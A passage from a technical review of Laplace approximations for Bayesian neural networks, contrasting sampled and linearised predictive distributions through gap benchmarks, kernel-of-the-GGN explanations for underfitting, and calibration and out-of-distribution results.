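They then tested wine, kin8nm and protein, each with standard and gap splits. In three of these six settings, the log-likelihood rose abruptly as they made more weights random and then levelled off. Larger networks tended to do best with inference over all their weights, except on the gap versions of wine and protein. None of the three datasets had caused trouble for MAP in 2019, and the test did not include sampled Laplace, so it adds little to the comparison of the two predictions.

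Averaging over every input also weakens the benchmark. If an input has no bearing on the target, removing its middle third is much like removing points at random, and a good model need not widen its error bars. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) therefore made gaps only along inputs that correlate strongly with the target, which gave six datasets: three from Boston housing, two from concrete and one from yacht. The yacht gap, for example, was along the Froude number, which relates a hull's speed to its length. The inclusion of irrelevant inputs may explain better than any property of the methods why so many of the original averages barely changed.

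The width of the gap also matters. With the middle tenth held out, the MAP network of Rønning and colleagues had a log-likelihood of 4.5 on naval, the same as on the standard splits. Mean-field VI did not deteriorate on naval either, and it lost only 0.4 nats on energy, though it already fitted energy poorly, with an error about five times that of MAP on the standard splits. The large failure was instead on yacht, where MAP lost about 77 nats.

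*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) reports the naval failure again with the original third-wide gaps. It tested two-layer networks on five of the gap datasets, and both MAP and VI failed completely on naval. The paper attributes this to large differences between the training and test sets. Its remedy, a prior meant to make uncertainty grow with distance from the data, helped most where VI was strongly overconfident. The paper plots a Laplace approximation before and after this correction, but reports gap scores only for the new method, MAP and VI.

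*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) measured calibration error on a regression task, although it tested unfamiliar data in general and not gaps. The task, PovertyMap, is to predict wealth from satellite images of countries absent from the training data. A last-layer Laplace approximation had a calibration error of 0.387, compared with 0.382 for MAP, and both were strongly overconfident. The noise level was fixed at 0.1 while typical errors were about 0.5, and the last-layer Gaussian added far too little variance to make a difference.

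## Why sampling from the Laplace posterior underfits

Linearised Laplace predicts better than sampled Laplace on almost every standard regression split, even though it makes one more approximation. Sampled Laplace predicts badly even at the training points, so we need to explain what goes wrong there and why linearising prevents it.

The underfitting was reported before the experiments on gaps. Foong et al. cite Neil Lawrence's 2001 PhD thesis, *Variational Inference in Probabilistic Models*, for the severe underfitting of the Laplace approximation, and Roy et al. cite it for the finding that the Laplace posterior gives substantial probability to functions that do not fit the training data. Foong et al. suggested that linearising makes up for a poor Gaussian approximation, but they gave no mechanism, and in 2024 Roy et al. still described the benefit as an open problem.

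In the August 2026 lecture *Bayesian deep learning, at DTU PhD school*, Hauberg considers two simple explanations. Training can stop short of an exact minimum, but keeping the gradient in the expansion makes no useful difference if the network is reasonably well trained. The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, which do cause trouble, but the sampled networks remain poor even when the GGN replaces the Hessian. Hauberg says the method worked tolerably on small networks and fails on larger ones.

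Immer and colleagues attribute the underfitting to a mismatch between the model used for inference and the one used for prediction, while Roy and colleagues attribute it to weight changes that the training data do not constrain.

### Inference in one model, prediction with another

Immer and colleagues argue that the sampled weights should be used in the linearised model rather than the original network. The GGN is the exact curvature of the linearised model, so for regression the Gaussian built from it is that model's posterior. Bayesian prediction averages a model's outputs over that same model's posterior, but running the original network with the sampled weights averages its outputs over the linearised model's posterior.

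Immer et al. treat using the GGN as a change of model, separate from the choice of posterior approximation. One could therefore linearise the network and use variational inference instead of the Laplace approximation, as they do on small problems. They also conclude that the Gaussian does not itself cause the underfitting, because it is the right posterior for the linearised model.

The first two steps are algebra and are correct, provided training reached a minimum. The recommendation to predict with the linearised model needs more support, because it concerns the quality of the predictions as well as the source of the covariance.

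### A step function and two weights

Immer and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a classifier that has only two weights. The inputs are −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6, with class 0 for the negative inputs and class 1 for the positive ones. The logit is

$$f(x) = 5\tanh(wx+b),$$

and both weights have a standard normal prior. The data do not determine where between −2 and 2 the class changes, so both weights are uncertain. The sign of the slope $w$ is not in doubt, though, since a negative slope misclassifies the data.

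Immer et al. drew 100,000 samples from the exact posterior with HMC. The posterior is symmetric in $b$ but skewed in $w$, with essentially no mass below $w=0$. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, the Laplace approximation extends equally far on both sides of the MAP estimate and puts mass on negative slopes.

The MAP estimate is $w = 0.414$, $b = 0$. The GGN gives $w$ a posterior standard deviation of 0.58, so 24% of the Gaussian's mass lies below $w = 0$. The mirror-image network, with $w=-0.414$, gets every training label wrong. Its likelihood is about $5\times10^{-12}$, compared with 0.91 for the MAP network, but the Gaussian density there is still 36% of its peak.

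The table gives the percentage of weight draws that predict the wrong class at three training inputs. By symmetry, the negative inputs give the same values.

| Prediction | $x=2$ | $x=4$ | $x=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, GGN covariance | 28% | 25% | 24% |
| Original network, exact Hessian | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Linearised network, GGN covariance | 19% | 0.3% | about 0% |

The first and last rows use the same Gaussian. At $x=6$ the tanh is nearly flat at the fitted weights, and the linearised model uses this small slope for all weights. A draw with a negative $w$ therefore lowers the logit only from 4.9 to perhaps 4.5. In the original network, the same draw moves the logit down the whole tanh curve to almost −5.

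At $x=3$, sampled Laplace predicts a distribution over class probabilities with two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0, while HMC and linearised Laplace both have a single peak near 1. Away from the boundary, the median of the sampled networks' predictions is still correctly close to 0 or 1, but a minority of networks predict the opposite class and pull the mean away from these values.

In this example, the Gaussian still produces draws with reversed slopes after linearising, but in the linear model they change the output only slightly at inputs where the fitted curve is flat. At $x=2$, where the curve is steeper, 19% of the linearised draws still predict the wrong class.

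### Why consistency is not enough

Using the same model for inference and prediction does not guarantee good predictions. Suppose we replace the network with its zeroth-order expansion, so that the output is $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ regardless of the weights. The likelihood then does not depend on the weights, so the posterior equals the prior, and uncertainty in the weights adds no uncertainty to the prediction at any input. Inference and prediction use the same model, but the predictions are those of the ordinary MAP network, which is overconfident in the gaps between training inputs.

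The linearised model is a much better substitute than that, but showing this requires comparing its predictions with those of the exact posterior or with data. Immer and colleagues do so in their benchmarks and in the step-function example, where they find that linearised Laplace closely resembles HMC. These comparisons support the linearised prediction, which the consistency argument does not do on its own.

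Sampling with the exact Hessian is a more direct test because the exact Hessian is the curvature of the original network's loss, which removes the mismatch. If the mismatch caused the underfitting, the underfitting should disappear too. In the step-function example, however, the share of reversed slopes falls only from 24% to 19%, and Immer et al. report that sampling underfits with every Laplace posterior they tried. The network $w_1w_2x$ also kept a standard deviation of 3.5 at its only training point, where the exact posterior has 0.1. Immer et al. describe the underfitting as a known problem of the Laplace approximation that gets much worse with the GGN.

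The opposite combination, linearised prediction with the exact-Hessian covariance, breaks the consistency rule, but it still matched the exact posterior in the same $w_1w_2x$ network.

A narrower version of the argument is consistent with these tests. The GGN posterior is often wider than the exact Hessian would justify, and the original network predicts poorly with weights sampled from this wider posterior. But even the exact Hessian measures curvature only at the MAP estimate. In the step-function example, the loss rises steeply once $w$ turns negative, which can't be seen from the second derivative at $w=0.414$.

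### Weight changes that leave the training predictions alone

Roy and colleagues ask in which directions the Gaussian is too wide. Stacking the Jacobians of the $N$ training points gives an $N\times P$ matrix $\mathbf J$, and the GGN for regression is $G = \mathbf J^\top\mathbf J/\sigma^2$. The GGN has zero curvature along a direction $v$ exactly when $\mathbf Jv = 0$, so moving the weights along $v$ leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order. These directions form the kernel of the GGN. Because $G$ is symmetric, its image consists of all directions orthogonal to the kernel. If the GGN has rank $r$, the image has $r$ dimensions and the kernel has $P-r$.

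Let $u_1,\dots,u_P$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, with positive eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_r$ and zeros after that. The posterior covariance splits in the same way:

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\tau}\,u_iu_i^\top}_{\text{image}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=r+1}^{P}u_iu_i^\top}_{\text{kernel}} .$$

Each draw from the Gaussian is the sum of the MAP estimate, an image component and a kernel component: $\theta = \hat\theta + \delta_{\text{im}} + \delta_{\text{ker}}$. The kernel component has the prior variance, $1/\tau$, however many times one observes the same inputs.

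At a training input the linearised model gives

$$f^{\text{lin}}_\theta(x_n) = f_{\hat\theta}(x_n) + J(x_n)\,\delta_{\text{im}},$$

since $J(x_n)\delta_{\text{ker}}=0$. The kernel component has no effect there, no matter how large it is. In the original network it does have an effect, because the training predictions are unchanged only to first order and the kernel component is not small.

For a network with 2,701 weights, 100 training points and $\tau=1$, the kernel has at least 2,601 dimensions. Within the kernel alone, a typical draw from the Laplace posterior moves the weights about 51 from their trained values, nearly as far as a typical draw from the prior lies from zero (about 52). There is little reason to expect a non-linear network to keep its fit over such a distance.

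The second-order expansion shows how the damage grows. Let $\kappa_i$ be the eigenvalues of the output's second-derivative matrix $F(x_n)$, restricted to the kernel. To this order, the kernel component alone adds

$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_i \kappa_i^2$$

to the variance at the training point. Nothing in the training data limits this sum, and a larger kernel can add more terms to it. In the $w_1w_2x$ network, the kernel has one direction with $\kappa=-1$, and $\tau=0.1$ gives a variance of 50, which is almost all of the excess in that example.

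Linearised Laplace, by contrast, has a firm upper limit. With $K=\mathbf J\mathbf J^\top/\tau$, the kernel matrix of the equivalent Gaussian process, the covariance of the linearised outputs at the training points is

$$\mathbf J\,\Sigma\,\mathbf J^\top = \sigma^2 K\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} .$$

If $k$ is an eigenvalue of $K$, the corresponding eigenvalue of this matrix is $\sigma^2k/(k+\sigma^2)$, which is less than $\sigma^2$. No diagonal entry of a symmetric matrix can exceed its largest eigenvalue, so the variance due to the weights is below the noise variance at every training point, for any number of weights and any prior precision. If a regression network's MAP estimate fits the data, linearised Laplace with a full GGN covariance can't make it lose that fit.

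### One function, many weight settings

Roy and colleagues use the term "reparameterisation" for a weight change that preserves the predictions. Some reparameterisations preserve the function at every input. For example, in the network $w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2x)$, multiplying $w_2$ by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing $w_1$ by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged. The equivalent weights form a curve, but a Gaussian has straight axes, so it assigns high density to some points on the curve and low density to others.

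In the same lecture Hauberg says that this breaks the rules of probability, because one function then has several density values. Roy et al. similarly write that the true posterior should assign each function a single density regardless of its weights. This part of the argument does not hold for the usual prior. The weight settings $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give the same function and so the same likelihood, but under a Gaussian prior with $\tau=1$ the first has about $e^{49}$ times the density of the second. The exact posterior over the weights has the same ratio. This breaks no rule of probability, because the probability of a set of functions is the total probability of all the weights that produce them.

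The $w_1w_2x$ network is enough to explain the underfitting without that claim. The Gaussian spreads along a straight tangent, while the weights that preserve the fit lie on a curve. In the linearised model, the tangent replaces the curve, so all weights along the tangent fit equally well. Roy et al. call this property of linearised Laplace invariance to infinitesimal reparameterisations.

### Experiments on the kernel

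Roy and colleagues tested the explanation on a sine curve, using a network with two hidden layers of ten units, small enough that they could compute the GGN exactly. They separated the Gaussian into its kernel and image parts and ran the original network with samples from each part. The excessive uncertainty at the training data came from the kernel part. They saw the same pattern in a small convolutional classifier trained on two classes of points drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

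Their other experiment varied the size of the kernel. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed its GGN from subsets of the training images. A GGN built from fewer images tends to have a lower rank and so a larger kernel. The trained network stayed the same.

For each subset, Roy et al. drew weights from the resulting Laplace posterior, ran the original network and measured its accuracy on the training data. Accuracy rose with the rank of the GGN. They take this as support for their explanation, since a higher rank leaves fewer directions with the full prior variance.

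The trend is what one would expect from their argument, but adding images to the sum changes more than the rank. An added image cannot reduce the curvature in any direction, so it also narrows the Gaussian within the column space of the curvature matrix. A narrower Gaussian keeps the sampled weights closer to the MAP estimate, where the linear expansion is more accurate, so the mismatch argument would also lead one to expect better accuracy. Scaling each partial sum up to the size of the full dataset would have reduced this confounding. The split of the Gaussian in the sine experiment is better evidence because both parts come from one fixed covariance.

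Immer and colleagues found that sampled Laplace got worse as they made the network deeper on a two-dimensional classification problem with 265 training points. This result is similarly ambiguous, because deeper networks have more weights per data point, which enlarges the kernel, and are also more non-linear in their weights.

### How the kernel produces in-between uncertainty

The kernel directions that ruin the sampled fit are also the ones that widen the linearised error bars in a gap. At an arbitrary input $x$, the kernel contributes

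$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=r+1}^{P}\bigl(J(x)u_i\bigr)^2$$

to the linearised variance. This sum is zero at every training input. At other inputs it is zero only if $J(x)$ is a linear combination of the training Jacobians. Otherwise some weight change alters the prediction at $x$ while leaving the training predictions alone to first order, and the Gaussian gives that change the full prior variance.

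In the three-weight network $v\tanh(wx+b)$, with data at −2 and 2, the kernel is a single direction, in which $w$ rises as $v$ falls slightly. This direction accounts for 72% of the variance at $x=0.6$ and 85% at $x=1$. It contributes nothing at the midpoint of the gap, where only the bias matters.

In-between uncertainty comes only from weight changes that alter predictions away from the training set but not on it. Changes that preserve the function everywhere, such as rescaling the two weights of $w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2x)$ while keeping their product fixed, have no first-order effect at any input, so they add no variance in a gap.

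Roy and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the original network. They consider a distribution over weights that can be reached from the MAP estimate by a continuous path along which no training prediction changes. The predictive variance is then zero at the training points, and positive at a new input if any of those weights changes the prediction there. The theorem covers changes of every order, whereas linearised Laplace captures only first-order changes. The theorem does not determine how large the variance should be.

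A good fit at the training data is almost no evidence that the error bars in a gap have the right width. Halving $\tau$, for example, doubles the kernel's contribution to the variance in a gap, but the variance at every training point still stays below $\sigma^2$. The error bars may be too wide because they include weight changes that would spoil the original network's fit, as in the three-weight network, or too narrow because they miss changes that act only through second-order terms.

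The shared directions also explain the drawback of fixing sampled Laplace with a stronger prior. A larger $\tau$ keeps the sampled weights close to the MAP estimate and restores the fit, but Roy et al. note that it also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero. Damping, which Ritter and colleagues used in 2018 to make sampled Laplace usable, also narrows the Gaussian.

### Where the two explanations disagree

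With a full GGN covariance, both explanations support using the linearised prediction, and they overlap. The linearised model and the original network differ most at the training data along directions in the kernel, because moving in those directions doesn't change the linearised outputs at the training points. Roy and colleagues can be read as identifying where the mismatch described by Immer and colleagues harms predictions most.

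If mismatch causes the underfitting, replacing the GGN with the exact Hessian should fix the sampled prediction. If the kernel is the cause, this should help only a little in a well-fitted network, where small residuals make the Hessian close to the GGN. The small examples support the kernel explanation here, although the exact Hessian did halve the variance along the kernel direction of the $w_1w_2x$ network.

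Sampled Laplace can underfit even when a network has more data than weights. Roy et al. write that this underfitting has been seen only when the weights outnumber the observations, but the step-function classifier has two weights and six data points. Its GGN has rank two, so the kernel contains only the zero vector, yet a quarter of the sampled networks misclassify $x=6$.

The regression benchmark contains a larger counterexample. The power dataset has four inputs and 9,568 data points, so a network with one hidden layer of 50 units has 301 weights and more than 8,000 training points on a standard split. With that many points per weight, the GGN could have full rank, although the paper does not report the rank. Sampled Laplace still scored 0.58 nats below linearised Laplace on the standard splits.

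The kernel argument can cover both cases if it is relaxed to include directions whose curvature is not exactly zero. If $\lambda_i$ is well below $\tau$, the variance in that direction is almost the prior's, and even a moderate $\lambda_i$ can leave the Gaussian too wide for a non-linear network. In the step-function example, the data add a curvature of 2.0 for $w$ and 0.46 for $b$, compared with a prior precision of 1. The rank alone is therefore too crude a measure, and the eigenvalues have to be compared with the prior precision. But these directions change the training predictions to first order, so they are not reparameterisations, and the failure comes from the Gaussian's shape more generally.

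The explanations also differ in what they imply for a diagonal covariance. Immer et al.'s reasoning implies that one should still linearise, because a diagonal GGN still approximates the linearised model's posterior. Under Roy et al.'s reasoning, linearising should help less, because a diagonal matrix does not have the same kernel as the Jacobians, so large weight changes in one direction no longer cancel at the training points.

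The upper limit on the variance shows how much is lost. If one keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix and inverts it, the linearised variances at the $N$ training points add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{J_i(x_n)^2}{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_m J_i(x_m)^2+\tau} \;<\; P\sigma^2 ,$$

where $J_i$ is the derivative with respect to weight $i$. The average variance can then be as high as $P\sigma^2/N$. With 2,701 weights and 100 training points, that is 27 times the noise variance, while a full covariance keeps every training point below the noise variance itself.

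Roy and colleagues plotted this comparison for a toy problem and found that linearising helped less with a diagonal covariance than with the full one. Immer and colleagues also found that linearised Laplace with a diagonal covariance was underconfident on their two-dimensional classification problem. Linearising protects the fit only to the extent that the covariance keeps the correlations between weights.

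## Calibration of the two predictions in classification

Too much weight uncertainty makes a regression network's error bars too wide. In a classifier, it lowers the predicted probabilities, often while the predicted class stays correct. Two papers, from 2020 and 2024, compare sampled and linearised Laplace directly on classifiers. Both used networks that were small even for their time, and few later studies have repeated the comparison.

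The scores below include the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to each of ten classes gives a negative log-likelihood of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$.

### Small tabular datasets

Immer and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units on eight UCI classification datasets of 214 to 6,435 data points. They used ten random splits of each dataset and chose each method's prior precision by its log-likelihood on validation data. Both Laplace predictions used a Gaussian posterior with the full GGN covariance. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and the ECE uses ten bins.

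| Dataset | NLL, MAP | NLL, sampled | NLL, linearised | ECE, MAP | ECE, sampled | ECE, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.056 | 0.185 | 0.055 |
| Breast cancer | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.127 | 0.033 |
| Ionosphere | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.092 | 0.238 | 0.089 |
| Glass | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.192 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.885 | 0.428 | 0.064 | 0.266 | 0.078 |
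| Waveform | 0.335 | 0.516 | 0.339 | 0.041 | 0.233 | 0.049 |
| Digits | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.478 | 0.141 |
| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.482 | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.037 |

Linearised Laplace beats sampled Laplace on both measures for all eight datasets. It did so again when the networks had only one hidden layer.

Sampled Laplace often predicted the right class with far too little confidence. On digits it classified 92% of the test points correctly, with an average confidence of between 45% and 60%. This range follows from the accuracy and the ECE, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. On the credit, cancer and waveform data, sampled Laplace was slightly more accurate than linearised Laplace, by at most 0.4 percentage points. Its accuracy was much worse only on some datasets, such as glass, where it was 46%, compared with 68% for linearised Laplace.

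Linearised Laplace compares much less favourably with the plain MAP network. MAP has the better log-likelihood on five datasets and the lower ECE on four, the four largest. On digits, linearising raised the ECE from 0.016 to 0.141. Since the linearised classifier misclassified only 3.6% of the test points, at least 0.105 of the 0.141 must come from underconfidence.

Part of the excess came from the Laplace posterior, not from linearising. Immer et al. also kept the linearised model but fitted its Gaussian by variational inference, which reduced the ECE on digits to 0.054. Their claim that the linearised predictions are the best calibrated overall is true only if these refined versions are included, and even these versions did not beat MAP on digits or satellite.

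### Image classifiers

For images, a full covariance was infeasible, so Immer and colleagues used a Kronecker-factored one, which ignores correlations between layers. The datasets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Each cell below gives accuracy, negative log-likelihood and ECE, averaged over five random seeds. Damping, which Ritter and colleagues used, narrows the Gaussian before sampling.

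| Data and network | MAP | Sampled | Sampled, damped | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2% / 0.061 / 0.006 | 92.9% / 0.576 / 0.315 | 93.1% / 0.304 / 0.111 | 98.4% / 0.054 / 0.007 |
| MNIST, mixed | 99.4% / 0.017 / 0.002 | 97.8% / 1.176 / 0.660 | 99.1% / 0.055 / 0.031 | 99.4% / 0.017 / 0.003 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.1% / 0.347 / 0.026 | 82.0% / 0.842 / 0.319 | 83.3% / 0.518 / 0.094 | 88.6% / 0.340 / 0.021 |
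| FashionMNIST, mixed | 91.4% / 0.258 / 0.017 | 84.4% / 0.942 / 0.411 | 91.2% / 0.265 / 0.024 | 92.3% / 0.244 / 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 77.4% / 0.680 / 0.045 | 72.5% / 1.274 / 0.390 | 77.4% / 0.661 / 0.012 | 77.4% / 0.679 / 0.043 |
| CIFAR-10, all convolutional | 80.9% / 0.605 / 0.066 | 21.7% / 2.114 / 0.095 | 80.8% / 0.588 / 0.052 | 81.4% / 0.601 / 0.084 |

In the first five rows, the ECE of sampled Laplace is between nine and 220 times that of linearised Laplace. The oddest case is the mixed network (three convolutional and three fully connected layers) on MNIST, where sampled Laplace classified 97.8% of the digits correctly with an average confidence of only about a third.

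Linearised Laplace and MAP perform similarly. Their ECEs differ by at most 0.005 in the first five rows, and the largest improvement in log-likelihood across all rows is 0.014 nats. These differences are not due to linearising alone. Immer et al. trained a separate network for each prior precision and then chose the best precision for each method, so the two columns may describe different trained weights. This is probably why linearised Laplace appears almost a percentage point more accurate on FashionMNIST.

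On CIFAR-10, damped sampling has a better log-likelihood and a lower ECE than linearised Laplace for both networks. The narrower Gaussian used in damped sampling does not fully explain the difference, because sampling still had a lower ECE when Immer et al. used the damped posterior for both predictions. On the mixed network, the ECE was 0.012 for sampling and 0.044 for the linearised prediction, almost the same as for MAP. On the all-convolutional network, it was 0.052 for sampling and 0.077 for the linearised prediction. The order was reversed for fully connected networks, where the ECE on FashionMNIST was 0.094 for sampling and 0.022 for the linearised prediction.

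Sampling may help here because it keeps the extra variance that linearising removes. This variance ruins the fit when the Gaussian is wide, but when the Gaussian is narrow it may be just enough to correct a mildly overconfident network, while the linearised prediction stays close to the MAP prediction. The method does not ensure that the added variance is the right amount, as the results for the fully connected networks show.

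Immer et al. also computed the linearised prediction in its Gaussian process form, using 3,200 training points. On the all-convolutional network, this gave an ECE of 0.017 and an accuracy of 81.0%. They attribute the improvement in ECE from 0.084 to the full covariance that the Gaussian process form uses implicitly. Linearising therefore does not necessarily lead to the poor ECE in the last row.

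### How a nearly useless classifier gets a low calibration error

On CIFAR-10 with the all-convolutional network, sampled and linearised Laplace have similar ECEs (0.095 and 0.084), but the sampled classifier gets almost four in five images wrong, and its log-likelihood is only 0.19 nats better than guessing. With a diagonal covariance, sampled Laplace has the lower ECE (0.097, compared with 0.348 for linearised Laplace), although its accuracy is only 21.7%, compared with 80.3%.

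This can happen because ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the sampled weights are far enough from the trained ones, the sampled networks disagree about almost every image. Averaging their predictions gives nearly equal probabilities for all ten classes, so the confidence falls towards 10%. The accuracy also falls towards 10%, so the gap is small. From the reported figures, the average confidence in this case was between 12% and 31%.

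Linearised Laplace mostly keeps the trained network's predicted classes. If its variance is too large, its confidence falls while its accuracy stays near 80%, and the whole difference counts as calibration error. The ECE of sampled Laplace should also rise at first as its Gaussian widens, because correct predictions lose confidence. Unlike the ECE of linearised Laplace, it should then fall, because those predictions become wrong and accuracy drops too.

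*Clustered Calibration* (2025) proves that a constant prediction can have a lower ECE than a more informative one. Suppose that half the inputs belong to a group in which 90% are positive, and half to a group in which 10% are. A model that predicts 80% for the first group and 20% for the second is slightly too cautious:

| Prediction | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0 | 0.69 |
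| 80% and 20% by group | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The two predictions rank in the opposite order by log-likelihood. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the expected negative log-likelihood is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for each input.

The problem also affects tuning. Weber and colleagues' software library lets users choose a classifier's prior precision by minimising the ECE. With sampled Laplace, this could select a precision so low that the classifier is worthless. Tuning by log-likelihood avoids this.

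*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* recommends reading the ECE together with the log-likelihood and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer coded as ones and zeros. It also checks whether its calibration results change with the choice of bins. Accuracy is worth reporting too, since it immediately reveals a collapsed classifier.

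### The 2024 comparison

Roy and colleagues used a LeNet, an early type of convolutional network, with 44,000 weights for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a residual network with about 270,000 weights for CIFAR-10. They approximated the full GGN by its leading eigenvectors rather than using diagonal or Kronecker-factored covariances, which would have made the test of their theory less clear. They averaged 20 draws for each prediction. The figures below come from their appendix, which also includes the MAP network.

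| Data | Measure | MAP | Sampled | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 98.8% | 15.7% | 93.0% |
| | NLL | 0.042 | 3.669 | 0.295 |
| | Reported ECE | 0.198 | 0.436 | 0.239 |
| FashionMNIST | Accuracy | 90.4% | 9.8% | 86.2% |
| | NLL | 0.279 | 4.507 | 0.423 |
| | Reported ECE | 0.125 | 0.518 | 0.147 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 91.3% | 71.7% | 86.3% |
| | NLL | 0.333 | 0.997 | 0.614 |
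| | Reported ECE | 0.282 | 0.221 | 0.337 |

Linearised Laplace has better log-likelihood and accuracy than sampled Laplace on all three datasets. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, sampled Laplace has a worse log-likelihood than uniform guessing. Unlike the sampled classifiers of 2020, it is overconfident here, with an average confidence of about 60% and an accuracy of 16% or less.

On CIFAR-10, however, linearised Laplace has the worse reported ECE, 0.337 against 0.221. Taken at face value, this would be an example of sampling giving better calibrated but less accurate predictions. But the figure can't be an ordinary ECE. Within any bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is no larger than the greater of their two distances from 1. Averaging over the bins gives

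$$\text{ECE} \le (1-\text{accuracy}) + (1-\text{average confidence}).$$

Linearised Laplace had an accuracy of 0.863 and an average confidence of 0.951 on CIFAR-10, so its ECE can't exceed 0.186, but the reported value is higher. The excess is larger for the MAP network on MNIST, whose reported ECE is 0.198 when at most 0.020 is possible. Giving every bin equal weight in the average, however few predictions it contains, might produce such values.

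The ordinary ECE is also at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so on CIFAR-10 it must lie between 0.088 and 0.186 for linearised Laplace and between 0.126 and 0.440 for sampled Laplace. These ranges overlap, so the published figures do not show which prediction was better calibrated. They also can't be compared with the ECEs from 2020.

Miani's work of November 2026 contains the same table, so it is not an independent replication. Both versions list a negative log-likelihood of 0.001 on FashionMNIST for Laplace diffusion, the sampling method that Roy and colleagues propose. This value can't be right, because 9.4% of the answers are wrong and a wrong answer means that the correct class had a probability of at most one half, so the score must be at least 0.065. The appendix gives 0.275.

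The MAP network has a better log-likelihood than linearised Laplace on all three datasets, by 0.25 nats on MNIST. The experiment's design may explain some of this gap. Roy et al. tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace and used the same value for the linearised prediction, which keeps the comparison between the two simple but puts the linearised prediction at a disadvantage. Using only 20 draws also adds noise to the averaged probabilities, which can change the predicted class.

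The low-rank approximation is another possible cause. On MNIST, Roy et al. ran the eigenvector algorithm for 2,000 steps, so it could find at most 2,000 eigenvectors. The remaining 42,000 or more directions received the full prior variance, even where the data supply some curvature. Linearised Laplace then preserves the fit at the training points less well than it would with an exact GGN.

Roy et al. had to use a large prior precision on CIFAR-10 to get meaningful samples. This explains why sampled Laplace kept 72% accuracy there, but it also made both posteriors compared in that row unusually narrow.

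### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has largely moved to last-layer Laplace, where the choice between the two predictions matters little because a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights gives both the same distribution over the logits. In their July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg write that most practical Laplace variants are now last-layer methods. They list linearised Laplace over all the weights for completeness but do not rate it.

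The danger of sampling many weights at once has not gone away. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) predicts whether a given language model will answer a given benchmark question correctly. Its network estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The paper compares six ways to predict 5,000 held-out answers:

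| Quantities sampled | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| None (MAP) | 0.285 |
| Ability | 0.258 |
| Difficulty | 0.293 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.383 |
| Both branches, fitted separately | 0.390 |
| Both branches, one joint Laplace fit | 0.467 |

Sampling ability alone improved on MAP, while sampling all the parameters from a joint fit was the worst of the six options. In the usual models of this kind, the logit is the discrimination multiplied by the difference between ability and difficulty. Sampling several factors of a product caused the problem in the two-weight network $w_1w_2x$, so these results are consistent with the earlier explanation. None of the six options uses a linearised prediction, which would have tested that explanation directly.

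Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, studied how quickly linearised Laplace becomes more certain as training data are added. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units on between 5 and 500 points from Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They used the full GGN covariance and prior precisions from 0.001 to 1. As the number of training points $N$ grew, the average variance of the logits on test points came closer to falling in proportion to $1/N$, whatever the prior precision.

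The reason is that the GGN is a sum over training points, so its eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to $N$. Once they are much larger than the prior precision, doubling the data halves the variance.

This result describes test points from the same two crescents as the training data, so it doesn't imply that the variance in a gap shrinks at the same rate. As Rosso and colleagues point out, if the Jacobian at an input is orthogonal to all the training Jacobians, the variance at that input is $\frac{1}{\tau}J(x)J(x)^\top$ regardless of $N$. More data from the same clusters may add little curvature in the parameter directions that affect the variance between them.

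The experiment also does not test calibration, since a variance can decline at the expected rate and still be ten times too small. The decline does not always occur, either. When Rosso et al. fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 with low-rank adaptation and applied a Laplace approximation to the added weights, the uncertainty stayed flat as they added fine-tuning data. They suspect that this is because the pre-training dataset is far larger.

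### Out-of-distribution detection and gaps between clusters

Many papers test a classifier's uncertainty by checking whether it is higher on images from a dataset the classifier wasn't trained on. Immer and colleagues scored each image by the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The values below are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training data, network | Unfamiliar data | MAP | Sampled | Linearised |
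|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | FashionMNIST | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.970 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | MNIST | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| FashionMNIST, mixed | MNIST | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | House numbers | 0.809 | 0.548 | 0.809 |
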